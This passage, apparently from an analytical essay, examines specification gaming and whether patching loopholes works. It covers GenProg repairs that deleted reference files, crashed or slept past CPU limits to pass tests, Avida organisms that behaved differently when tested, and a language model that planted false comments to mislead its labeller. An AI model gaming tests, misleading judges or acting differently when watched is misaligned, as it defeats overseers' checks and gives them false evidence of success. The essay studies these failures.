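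This is the clearest success for patching in GenProg's history, because adding one test after the exploit led to a good repair on the next run. The exploit may not have surprised Weimer and colleagues, who present the run with five tests as a deliberate experiment, leaving out the POST test to see how much it mattered. They also defend the result as a reasonable quick fix, safer than the common practice of switching a server to read-only mode during an attack. An owner might accept it to stop an intruder quickly, but not if customers order through a web form.

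Two of the ten repairs in the same paper removed functions in the same way, and the researchers left them as they were. One was to indent, a program that tidies the layout of source code, which could loop forever on certain comments. GenProg removed the code that handled one of the two styles of comment. The other was to a Tetris game called atris, which had a security hole in the code that located each player's saved preferences. GenProg removed that code, so every player got the default settings. The paper describes the technique as one that "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test guards it. Each added test protects one more function, much as each new rule in the vase example protects one more colour. A small web server has few enough functions that someone could list them all.

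When researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg, they found another example, a sorting program that passed its tests by returning an empty list. Weimer reports that more tests produced a better repair, but doesn't say which tests or how many rounds it took to arrive at them.

### Faults in the testing set-up

In the other three cases, the fault was in the software that ran and judged the candidates, so the exploits would have worked even if the tests had covered every function of the program.

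Some tests ran a candidate program and compared its output file with a file of correct output. One candidate deleted the correct file and produced no output, and the comparison counted as a pass. In the version that Lehman and colleagues give, many perfect scores appeared at once after several generations, and the researchers found that one candidate had deleted all the reference files. From then on every other candidate got full marks too, though the programs were plainly still broken. A check for empty output would not have been enough in that version, since the test must have accepted any output once the reference was missing.

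The researchers' first paper had warned that a program that removes a temporary file could evolve into one that wipes the whole disk, and it recommended running the tests in a virtual machine or similar sandbox. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer used a virtual machine when they extended the method to low-level code in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010). But a virtual machine protects only the computer outside it, so a candidate can still delete a reference file stored inside. The structural fix would be to keep the reference file outside, copy out the candidate's output and compare the two there. Nobody recorded whether the team did this.

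**The crash that counted as a pass.** When a program ends on a Unix system, the system reports the outcome as a single number. Some bits of that number hold the program's own exit code, in which zero means success, and others show whether the system had to kill the program. The team was repairing PHP, a programming language for websites, and PHP's testing software and GenProg's read different bits. GenProg evolved a version of PHP that always crashed, and the crash registered as a pass. Weimer doesn't give a patch, but he asks who would be responsible if this happened at a company, given that the fault lay in how two pieces of software fitted together.

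Random changes to a program easily create infinite loops, so the researchers had to limit how long a candidate could run. One set-up did this by limiting processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept for ever, and they never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

The processor limit was a safeguard the researchers had added, and the search got round it. Of the GenProg examples, this one best matches the claim that new exploits follow fixes, but only partly, because the limit was not a response to an earlier exploit. Weimer and colleagues had recommended limiting execution time in their first paper, as a precaution against loops that arise by accident. It is also unclear how well the sleeping programs scored, since neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues explain how a program that never finished could pass a test.

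The obvious patch is to limit elapsed time instead. Forrest and colleagues already gave zero to candidates that ran for more than about five seconds, which would have dealt with sleeping programs if those five seconds were elapsed time. Schulte and colleagues stopped everything after eight seconds, but the limit was hard to enforce because some candidates kept running after the usual signals to terminate. The tools that turned mutated code into a runnable program also often hung, so the limit had to cover that step as well as the tests.

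Weimer mentions the sleeping programs alongside others that caused trouble without gaining anything by it. Some killed the process that had started them, some used up memory until the operating system shut down GenProg itself, and some emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected them of sending spam. A sandbox that blocks email and caps memory deals with these accidents, but it does nothing about a server that has lost a function.

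### Three checks for a test

Based on these failures, Weimer suggested that anyone who writes tests for automated repair ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass the test.

He gives two examples of tests that go wrong. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, including an empty program or one that crashes at once. The other passes any program whose output doesn't contain a certain bad phrase, including a program that prints nothing. Both tests check only that something bad doesn't happen. Tests for bugs easily end up like this because the complaint is usually that the program hangs or crashes. The negative test for the web server avoided the problem by sending the attack, then requesting an ordinary page and failing the candidate unless the correct page came back.

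The checks are cheap, since anyone can write the three programs in a few minutes and run them before the search begins. They amount to trying the laziest exploits by hand, much as the developers of MiMo-V2.6 later had a hack agent attack their training tasks. They would have caught some of GenProg's exploits in advance but not all:

| Exploit | Loophole | Patch on record | Would the checks have caught it? |
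|---|---|---|---|
| Web server drops POST requests | No test submitted data | A sixth test | No |
| Sort returns nothing | Tests checked only the order | More tests | Yes, with the empty program |
| Candidate deletes the reference output | Candidates could delete the file, and the test accepted its absence | Not specified | No |
| Program always crashes | Two pieces of testing software read the result differently | Not specified | Yes, with the crashing program |
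| Program sleeps for ever | The limit counted only processor time | Not specified | Only with a loop that sleeps |

The checks miss the web server problem because an empty server can't return a page. It would have failed the five tests, so the tests would have looked sound. They didn't cover one function, and only someone who knows what the server is for could notice that. The checks also miss the deleted file, because an empty program leaves the reference file in place and then fails the comparison. Adding a fourth question, whether a program can pass by changing the files that the test relies on, would cover this case.

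The sleeping programs show how much the result of a check depends on how someone carries it out. Most people would naturally write an infinite loop that counts or does nothing over and over, which keeps the processor busy. That loop would have hit the limit on processor time and failed, and the researchers would have concluded that their safeguard worked. The crashing program also has to go through the complete set-up, because PHP's testing software and GenProg's might each have handled a crash correctly when run separately.

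Before a search, GenProg automatically checked that the original program compiled, passed all the positive tests and failed all the negative ones. This caught many of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs, but the check covered only the original program, so it couldn't show how a bad candidate might pass the tests. It also might not catch a test that was only temporarily correct. Weimer found, for example, large open-source projects with tests that passed only if the date was before 31 December 2012.

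Weimer summed up the lesson as a formula: the quality of a repair is the lower of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. If the tests for a sorting program check only the order of the output, a better search won't make the program sort any better. The formula is a rule of thumb, since he offers no scale for measuring either quantity. It is also milder than the argument from precedent, because it implies that a stronger search stops helping once the tests become the limit but never makes things worse. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, greater capability often did make things worse.

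The rule puts the burden on whoever writes the tests, and Weimer thought researchers had been trusting those people too readily. He noted that software can generate inputs that exercise most of a program, but that generating the correct output for each one is much harder. Without those outputs, an automatic tester can do little more than report crashes.

### What "worked" meant

Lehman and colleagues describe three of the five exploits: the empty sort, the deleted files and the sleeping programs. They report that the experimenters "eventually" fixed all three by changing the score or the rules. If so, GenProg is evidence against the claim that case-by-case patching can't keep up, at least for an optimiser of its strength.

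The details behind this verdict are hard to find. Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's talk for the sort and the sleeping programs, but Weimer mentions a successful remedy there only for the sort. For the deleted files, they cite the paper by Schulte and colleagues, which doesn't include that story. Weimer, Forrest and Schulte are all co-authors of the collection, so the verdict probably rests on the memory of people who were there. Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, so "eventually" could mean one extra test or months of work.

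It is also unclear how they judged that the final programs were properly debugged. In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues had defined a repair as a set of changes that makes a program pass all its tests, and they acknowledged that this definition made every such result acceptable. The empty sort also met that definition until someone added more tests.

They checked more than their definition required. They read the repairs for 16 programs and judged them acceptable. For three programs that run websites, they also replayed real traffic and sent 100,000 randomly generated requests. None of the three failed more of the random requests after the repair than before. The repaired programs also withstood ten variations on each original attack, so the repairs did more than block one particular input. The web server repaired with six tests, one of the three, handled 138,226 real requests with no noticeable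 loss.

One of the three repairs shows how such checks can miss lost functionality. GenProg had fixed a security hole in PHP by disabling part of a text-replacement function, so it no longer replaced single characters. The researchers knew this from reading the code. They then ran a university's room-booking system on the repaired PHP, using a day of real requests, and almost nothing changed. The booking system called the function in 28 places, but 11 of those replaced longer strings, and many of the others seldom ran or had nothing to replace.

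The same researchers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, returned to the question in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They write that tests describe only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to build a program that passes them and fails elsewhere. Researchers now usually compare an automatic repair with the one a human developer wrote. This standard is stricter than the one the team used in 2012, and they think it is probably too strict. Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out that earlier evaluations had often judged repairs with the same tests used to produce them.

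## The faulty GenProg repairs that nobody had noticed

Weimer's team had caught the exploits he described in his talk. In 2015, other researchers re-examined the repairs the team had published as successes and found that almost all of them were wrong.

### 55 bugs at about $8 each

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) tested the later version of GenProg on 105 bugs in eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code. To avoid picking easy cases, the researchers searched the programs' histories for points where a developer's change made a program pass a test it had previously failed. They gave GenProg the version from before each change, along with the project's own tests, and made ten attempts at each bug on rented cloud computers. GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 bugs. The experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per successful repair.

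A bug counted as repaired if the changed program passed all the tests. When the researchers let every attempt run to the end, they got 318 distinct repairs for the 55 bugs, and they wrote that they had not inspected them all. They compared two of the repairs with the developers' own fixes and found that both did essentially the same thing. They also said that developers would have to check any repair before using it.

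### Rechecking the published repairs

For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the 414 GenProg repairs from that experiment. They applied each one, recompiled the program and compared its output on the test inputs with the correct output. They called a repair *plausible* if the repaired program's output was correct for every test input. All 414 should have been plausible, but only 110 were.

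| Program | Bugs | Reported as repaired | With a plausible repair | With a correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 44 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| libtiff (image library) | 24 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Python | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lighttpd (web server) | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Four others | 17 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 comes entirely from PHP and libtiff. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only for an exit code indicating success, so a repaired libtiff could produce the wrong image and still pass.

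The PHP test setup had two faults. It misread an exit code, which was the fault behind Weimer's story of the PHP that always crashed. It also used a test script written in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the version of PHP under repair, so a bad repair could make the script report success when a test had failed.

Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 plausible repairs and judged five correct, three for one Python bug and two for one PHP bug. For each of the other 105 repairs, they wrote a new test that the repaired program failed, so the verdict doesn't depend on their opinion of the code. GenProg had therefore fixed 2 bugs rather than 55, at about $200 each. Part of the shortfall is due to the benchmark, because 36 of its 105 "bugs" were places where developers had deliberately changed what the program did.

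The 2012 spot check had been unlucky. The researchers compared two repairs with human fixes. The one for the Python bug was correct, and the other came from a run in which people had given GenProg hints about where to make the change.

Of the 110 plausible repairs, 104 only deleted or skipped one piece of the program, although their code often looked more complicated. Usually, as with the web server's POST requests, no other test used the feature that contained the bug. One repair left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a badly written safety check from libtiff and reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

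### A program that could only delete

If nearly every plausible repair was a deletion, a much simpler program might do as well as GenProg. Qi and colleagues built one called Kali. It can delete a line or block, force a condition to always be true or false, or make a function return early. This gives it fewer than 1,700 candidates for each bug, which it tries in a fixed order, with no evolution.

On the same 105 bugs, with the faulty tests corrected, Kali found plausible repairs for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Qi and colleagues note that Kali's deletions often point to the code a developer needs to change, though they don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs.

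Kali is also a good way to find weak test suites. Unlike Weimer's three checks, it tries many programs that each lack one thing, so it would probably have caught the web server that lost its POST requests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes a Java version built for this purpose. In that paper's experiment, Java versions of GenProg and Kali and a third tool called Nopol produced repairs that passed all the tests for 47 bugs, but only 9 of the bugs had correct repairs, according to the summary in *ARJA* (2017).

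### Two rounds of patching

Qi and colleagues also corrected the faulty test scripts, added new tests that exposed the wrong repairs, and reran GenProg from the random starting points that had led to them. It produced 13 new repairs for two of the bugs. These passed all the tests, old and new, but were also wrong. Qi and colleagues then wrote two more tests and ran GenProg again, and it produced no repairs.

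This is one of the few cases where someone recorded the number of patching rounds. The exploits stopped after two rounds, but blocking the wrong repairs didn't lead GenProg to find correct ones.

One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have built a correct repair from the statements already in the program. A later system called SPR could build correct repairs for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only 3 of those repairs. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the bugs had only one failing test. A candidate either passed that test or scored no higher than the original program.

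### Tests the tool had not seen

Qi and colleagues wrote their new tests after seeing the repairs, whereas Smith, Barr and colleagues set theirs aside in advance for *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 buggy programs that students submitted for six small assignments in a programming course, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two separate sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly with software, so that it exercised every branch of a model answer.

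In the main experiment, GenProg worked on the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. Using only those tests, it found a repair for 60% of the programs. The researchers then ran the repaired programs on the other set of tests, which GenProg had not used. The median repair passed 75% of these tests, and the average was 69%. When a program had already passed most of the instructor's tests, a repair was at least as likely to break tests in the other set as to fix them.

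A repair is *overfitted* if it passes the tests used to make it but fails others. Smith and colleagues give the example of a student's program for finding the median of three numbers, which failed one of the six generated tests. GenProg used those tests to repair it, adding a rule that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The repaired program passed all six tests, but it gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, which the student's version had got right. Its score on the instructor's seven tests fell from six to five.

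GenProg's repairs overfitted less when it had more of the instructor's tests. They overfitted much more when it used the generated tests, even though those covered every branch of the model answer. GenProg removes unnecessary changes at the end of a search, but this made no difference to overfitting.

The students' own final programs overfitted too, and the difference between them and GenProg's repairs was not statistically significant. The students never saw the tests, only how many they had passed. They were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

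### Checking against a specification

Even unseen tests cover only some inputs. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues used the same six assignments but wrote a formal specification for each, stating the required output for any valid input. They then used a tool called Pex to search for inputs on which a repaired program broke the specification. Pex can miss errors, so their counts of correct repairs are, if anything, too high.

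GenProg produced repairs for 281 of 1,143 faulty programs, and 18 of those repairs were correct. Eight of the 18 corrected only the text that a program read or printed, not its logic. For the assignment to find the smallest of four numbers, GenProg produced repairs for 115 programs, and two were correct.

Zemín and colleagues then added over 100 tests per assignment, and later over 1,000. GenProg hit its one-hour time limit on every program. Nopol did much better. With the original tests it produced 29 repairs, of which 6 were correct. With the first batch of extra tests it produced 8, of which 6 were still correct, so the extra tests had removed 21 wrong repairs and no correct ones.

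A third tool, Angelix, had mixed results. On the smallest-number assignment, it produced 31 repairs without the extra tests, all wrong, and 9 with the first batch of them, all correct. With the larger batch, it produced none. Better tests can therefore lead to better repairs, but only if the tool can build a correct repair and has time to run all the tests.

### Why the failures went unnoticed

Of the 414 published GenProg repairs, 409 were wrong. The GenProg stories that people retell, such as the empty sort and the deleted reference files, are a handful of cases that were easy to notice, because a program that returns nothing looks absurd and a run in which every candidate suddenly gets full marks looks suspicious. Most of the wrong repairs were harder to notice because they were small deletions in large programs and produced the passing scores the researchers hoped to see.

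Lehman and colleagues' conclusion that patching eventually worked therefore covers only the exploits that somebody had noticed. The published repairs had been wrong for three years before anyone reported checking them systematically, and during that time other researchers cited the 55 fixes as fact. In one study, researchers asked developers questions about some of GenProg's repairs to see how easy the code was to maintain. Qi and colleagues point out that the study does not indicate whether any of the developers thought the repairs were wrong.

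Noticing one exploit didn't lead people to the others that used the same loophole. Weimer described the crashing PHP in 2013, but Qi and colleagues worked out how many published PHP repairs had passed because of faults in the test set-up. By the time they submitted their paper, GenProg's developers had fixed the handling of crashes. However, the test script still ran on the copy of PHP being repaired, and libtiff's tests still checked only the exit code. The structural fix would have been to run the script on a separate, unmodified copy of PHP.

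Each way of finding the wrong repairs took more work than the last. Comparing outputs exposed 304 of them, and anyone with the published files could have done it. Finding the other 105 required studying each repair and writing a test for it. Keeping some tests out of the search reduces this work, but only until researchers add those tests to the score. They then need new ones to find out what the next round of repairs has broken.

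### How GenProg's creators and the field responded

GenProg's creators accepted much of the criticism of their benchmark. On GenProg's *Experiments* page, they call the 2012 version "deprecated" and discourage its use in favour of a corrected one. They describe the corrected version in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015), which reports that libtiff's tests run only 25% of the statements in the parts of the program that contain the bugs. They still let PHP test itself, to stay close to what PHP's developers had intended. On RepairBenchmarks, the corrected benchmark's website, they thank Qi and colleagues, call libtiff's tests "particularly weak" and link to the stricter versions that Qi's team wrote.

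In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that GenProg mattered mainly because it showed that a program could produce useful repairs for real bugs in large, ordinary software, which few researchers had seriously tried. One good repair is enough to prove that, so the claim still holds after the audit, though it rests on far fewer examples than people had thought. Qi and colleagues also rechecked 11 bugs from GenProg's early papers and judged the repairs for 9 of them incorrect. The other two bugs were in demonstration programs of under 30 lines.

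Le Goues and colleagues also defend some repairs that differ from the developers' own. OpenLDAP, a directory server, had a bug that let an attacker shut it down with a malformed request. GenProg deleted the faulty loop, which also left the server unable to handle request types numbered above 127. No user would notice, because OpenLDAP has only 30 request types.

This is a fair objection to counting every departure from the human fix as an error. It applies less to Qi and colleagues, who backed each verdict with an input that the program handled wrongly. For example, a gzip that can't decompress ordinary files is broken whether or not its patch matches the human fix.

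After 2015, researchers stopped treating a full score as proof of a correct repair. Many now check repairs with unseen tests or large numbers of random inputs, as well as comparing them with the developer's fix. Predicting whether a repair is overfitted has become a research topic of its own, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024). One of the tools it covers, PatchZero, prompts a language model to label each repair "correct" or "overfitting".

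Repair tools have also begun to use information beyond the tests. Prophet learned from past human fixes what good repairs tend to look like, and it correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs in the 2012 benchmark. Language models can write many more kinds of repair than GenProg could, including more kinds that pass the tests but are wrong. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists overfitting to tests as a persistent risk, along with repairs that hide a bug's symptoms without fixing it.

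## How many rounds of patching other evolved systems needed

GenProg stopped producing wrong repairs for two bugs after two rounds of new tests. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of evolved systems, including robots, simulated animals and programs that copy themselves. Nine of their cases, including GenProg, mention patching a loophole. In five, one patch or one batch of patches seems to have been enough. In three, the first patch failed, and only one of those three has a recorded successful fix. The account of GenProg, the ninth case, doesn't give the number of rounds.

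### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, studies evolution with a program called Avida. It runs "digital organisms", short strings of commands that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Avida also gives the organisms numbers. If an organism does something useful with them, such as adding two together, Avida runs its code faster, so it leaves more copies.

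Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. The research later showed, as Caltech announced in 2001, that slow copiers can displace fast ones if mutations harm the slow ones less on average. To study resistance to mutation by itself, he had to stop copying speeds from improving. He made Avida pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

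Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test, so Avida put them back among the others, where the numbers varied and they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

His first patch was to give the test the same random mix of numbers as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because the organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped them up. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability *p*. It gets through the test with probability 1 − *p*, and afterwards it benefits from the task a fraction *p* of the time. Its expected benefit is therefore roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.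 Avida tested an organism only when it mutated, so one that got through could leave any number of exact copies that were never tested.

Testing each mutant ten times might not have stopped copying rates from slowly rising. An organism with *p* = 0.5 would get through all ten tests less than once in a thousand attempts, but one with *p* = 0.05 would still get through about 60% of the time. The extra tests would therefore have favoured organisms that performed the task more rarely.

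Ofria instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because he was now measuring copying where he wanted to limit it, so organisms no longer gained anything by behaving differently in a test.

An article in Discover (2005) told the story 13 years before the 2018 collection. It describes Ofria killing off every organism with a beneficial mutation, but gives a simpler motive, which was to see what would happen if he stopped adaptation.

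### Jumping creatures and collapsing carbon

Peter Krcah, a researcher in Prague, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that got about 7 cm off the ground. It also produced tall towers that scored well by standing still.

Krcah then scored each creature by how far from the ground its initially lowest block got, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. Some of the resulting creatures were extremely tall and had apparently improved their jumps nearly tenfold. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

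Both scores went wrong because a creature could raise the measured point without jumping:

| Score | What Krcah wanted it to reward | What else it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Leaping upwards | Being tall |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Getting off the ground | Turning upside down |

He could have measured how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting height. Towers and toppling poles wouldn't have gained much, because a tower's centre of gravity doesn't rise and a toppling pole's mostly falls. But a creature that started folded up could have scored well by standing up. Lehman and colleagues don't report a third attempt.

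William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State, worked with physicists who were looking for new stable carbon structures similar to buckyballs, which are hollow, ball-shaped molecules. Stable structures have low energy, so the search scored each structure using the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had checked thoroughly. The search found very low energies by putting every atom at the same point in space.

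The physicists objected that the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team replied that the model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer coincide, and the team ran the search again. It found more structures with very low energy, but these broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

This is the clearest case in the collection of people giving up on patching, but they gave up after one patch, so it doesn't show that the model was beyond repair. Two or three more corrections might have been enough, or hundreds of errors might have remained. The physicists had presumably checked their model against arrangements of atoms that could exist, whereas the search could try any arrangement.

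### Repairs that held

In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network to control its joints. He scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving.

Sims closed this loophole by letting each body settle before scoring began, so a tall creature had already fallen over and had no stored energy left to use. In a version where creatures had to reach a target, he made taller ones start farther away. Neither repair banned tall bodies, which might have been useful for walking.

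Krcah built on Sims's work and still had trouble with tall creatures. Giving creatures time to settle before scoring stops them from turning height into speed, but it doesn't help when the score rewards height itself. A patch that works for one scoring rule may therefore be useless for another, even when the creatures and their world are similar.

The other repairs that held were mostly to the simulated world:

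| Case | Exploit | Repairs on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, running | Tall bodies fell over | Time to settle before scoring | Other ways of moving evolved |
| Sims, swimming and jumping | Creatures gained free energy by twitching or by knocking their own parts together | Fixes to the physics code | Realistic movement |
| Ellefsen, learning what to eat | Networks relied on food and poison alternating | Random order | Solved |
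| Cheney, soft robots | Tiny bodies sank into the ground and the simulator pushed them out | More damping, a larger minimum size and finer time steps | More realistic movement |
| NERO, a video game | Characters wiggled up walls | Fix for a bug in the game engine | Characters walked round the walls |
| GenProg | Three exploits | Changes to the score or rules, number unknown | Closed "eventually" |
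| Ofria, copying rates | Organisms stopped copying during tests | Random inputs, then tracking of lineages | Closed by the second repair |
| Krcah, jumping | Tall bodies stood still | A new score | Exploited again, with no later repair reported |
| Punch, carbon | Atoms sat on one point | A ban on coinciding atoms | Exploited again, then abandoned |

The number of rounds depends on what counts as one system. Sims appears twice in the table because he had separate trouble with running, swimming and jumping. Each exploit took one repair to close, but the whole project took at least three before the creatures moved as he had hoped. Both counts are fair, but only the project total measures how much work it took to get a usable system.

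The kind of repair doesn't explain which repairs held. Sims and Krcah both changed how they scored a creature, and Cheney's team and the physicists both corrected a simulation. Ellefsen and Ofria are the most useful comparison, because both randomised something that had been too regular.

Kai Olav Ellefsen and his colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were edible. Food and poison always alternated, so networks with almost no connections scored well by eating every second object. Once the order was random, a network could do well only by learning which objects were edible. In Ofria's experiment, random inputs hid which environment an organism was in, but the test still covered only a small sample of its behavior, so an organism could get through by luck.

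Patches lasted when they removed what the exploit depended on and left no easier way to score well than doing the intended task. Settling removed the stored energy, and a random order removed the pattern. Krcah's new score left another easy way to score well, and the physicists' patch ruled out one bad arrangement of atoms, but the model could still be wrong about others.

It is easier to see that a patch is too narrow after it fails. Lehman and colleagues call Ofria's random inputs the "logical step", and nothing about the idea looked narrow beforehand. Saying that a patch "held" means only that nobody reported another exploit before the project ended. The search also didn't get stronger during the project, whereas it does when developers train a larger model on the same tasks.

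### Why the anecdotes give no failure rate

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for stories. They received 90 and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Because the stories were selected this way, the five cases out of nine in the table where one repair was enough don't show how often one repair is enough in general.

The collection can't show how often exploits occur, because nobody sends in a story about a score that worked the first time. The editors wanted surprising stories, which favours strange exploits over dull ones. A score that took ten small corrections to a single coefficient would make a poor anecdote, even though it would be more informative about patching than a somersaulting tower. People also tend to tell stories that have an ending, so the accounts often finish with the repair that worked, and a project that someone quietly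 dropped is less likely to appear.

Published papers have the same problem. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and that reviewers often punish those who don't. Their collection includes some of the missing rounds, but only those that somebody noticed and remembered.

The editors think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers mean to select for and what they actually select for. This is an impression from experience, and they suggest a survey to measure how often such surprises occur. They also say that experienced researchers get better at predicting what evolution will do, but still see comical results when they start on a new simulation.

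### The sequel and its learned systems

Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in 2026. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts from the researchers involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The collection focuses on surprises that came up while researchers were trying to do something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave. The same selection effects apply. Many of the stories don't describe a repair, but several do, including the one about the *Pokémon* agent that watched flowers.

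Two repairs removed something the system had been using. In one experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable, partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the policy's controls and retrained it, and it succeeded without them.

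The other was ACES, in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs. It was meant to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that falsely described puzzles as needing skills such as tree traversal, and the second model labelled the puzzles accordingly. The researchers then showed the second model only the code, so no comment could mislead it.

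In two other cases the researchers made the judge harder to fool, though not impossible. People were training a robot hand to grasp objects by comparing video clips of it, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which they say dealt with "this particular problem". Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, used a classifier to score the answers. The search found prompts that led the classifier to call safe answers unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which they found harder to fool.

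Sometimes more exploits followed a patch. Researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the playing area and penalized agents for leaving it. The agents then developed the strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes. But the seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of the seekers' ramps by forcing them through a corner of the new outer walls, which exploited a flaw in the patch itself. Dharna and colleagues don't mention a repair for either of the later exploits.

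Accounts differ on whether the StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield are another case of a second loophole appearing after a patch. In the same project, agents earned points for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies can regrow their shields, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched this. However, Jakob Foerster, who supplied the battlefield story, places it in the first experiments, which didn't use these extra points. If he is right, the agents found the two loopholes under different scores, and neither resulted from patching the other.

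These cases resemble the evolved ones in how the exploits worked and which kinds of repair people tried, but we can learn less from them about what happens inside a policy after a repair. ACES collected puzzles and Rainbow Teaming collected prompts, and neither needed to retrain a network. For the learned policies, it is unclear from the accounts whether the researchers retrained from scratch or continued from a network that had already learned the exploit.

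### How the stories lost their repairs

The lesson drawn from Ofria's experiment changed considerably in the retelling. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, found the experiment in a Chinese social media post and traced it back to the 2018 collection. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, then presented it as a real case of an AI that behaves well while people are testing it and badly once they can no longer stop it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about.

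The parallel is good in one respect, since the organisms did behave differently in the test, but they didn't plan to. Mutation produced many variants, and Ofria's test deleted the ones it detected. The second patch worked, but Muehlhauser's summary ends with the random strategy that defeated the first, and the second patch's success appears only in the long quotation below it.

Dharna and colleagues leave out even more, describing the organisms that stopped copying in the test but neither of Ofria's repairs. Later they argue that retraining a model after each new exploit can't reliably prevent it from exploiting weaknesses nobody has foreseen, and cite Ofria's research as part of the evidence. They also cite two of their own anecdotes, about a language model that turned every story into a wedding party and another that remarked that it was probably being tested, but neither includes a patch.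 The claim may well be true, and they cite two other papers for it, but of these three cases only Ofria's involved repeated patching, and the last repair worked.

Weimer first told the GenProg stories in a 2013 talk, as advice to engineers. When Lehman and colleagues retold them five years later, they mainly wanted to convince biologists and others that digital evolution is creative, though they also pointed out the connection to AI safety. The exploits mattered more for that purpose than the repairs, so they cover the repairs to all three exploits in one sentence. From there, the story of the empty sort reached general readers through Janelle Shane's book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), along with other stories of AI doing something unexpected.

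The collection also leaves out the audit by Qi and colleagues, the most important thing that had happened to GenProg since Weimer's talk. It calls the program "often successful" three years after that audit. A reader who knows only the anecdotes will think GenProg is a good repair tool that had a few funny lapses, all of them now fixed.

Eurisko isn't in either collection, and its stories spread separately. Johnson's 1984 article brought H59, the rule that took false credit, to a wider audience but left out the repair. In 2017 Peter Vamplew and colleagues used H59 as an example in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, which argues that a safe AI should weigh several objectives instead of maximising a single number. The commenter on the vase post used the wargame story to argue that new exploits follow patches. The comment includes the changes to the game's rules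 but omits Lenat's nightly help and the scheduled rise in technology level.

By 2020, Eurisko and GenProg were both on the list of specification gaming examples that DeepMind published with a blog post. A list like this shows how widespread the problem is, and it only needs to give each system's goal and what the system did instead. It is poor evidence about patching, because readers can't tell an exploit that someone fixed in an afternoon from one that ended a project.

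## When repeated patching runs out of loopholes, and what a stronger search changes

Nobody knows how many loopholes remained in these systems when people stopped patching them. A simple model shows why that number may matter less than how hard the remaining loopholes are to find.

### Twice the search, one more exploit

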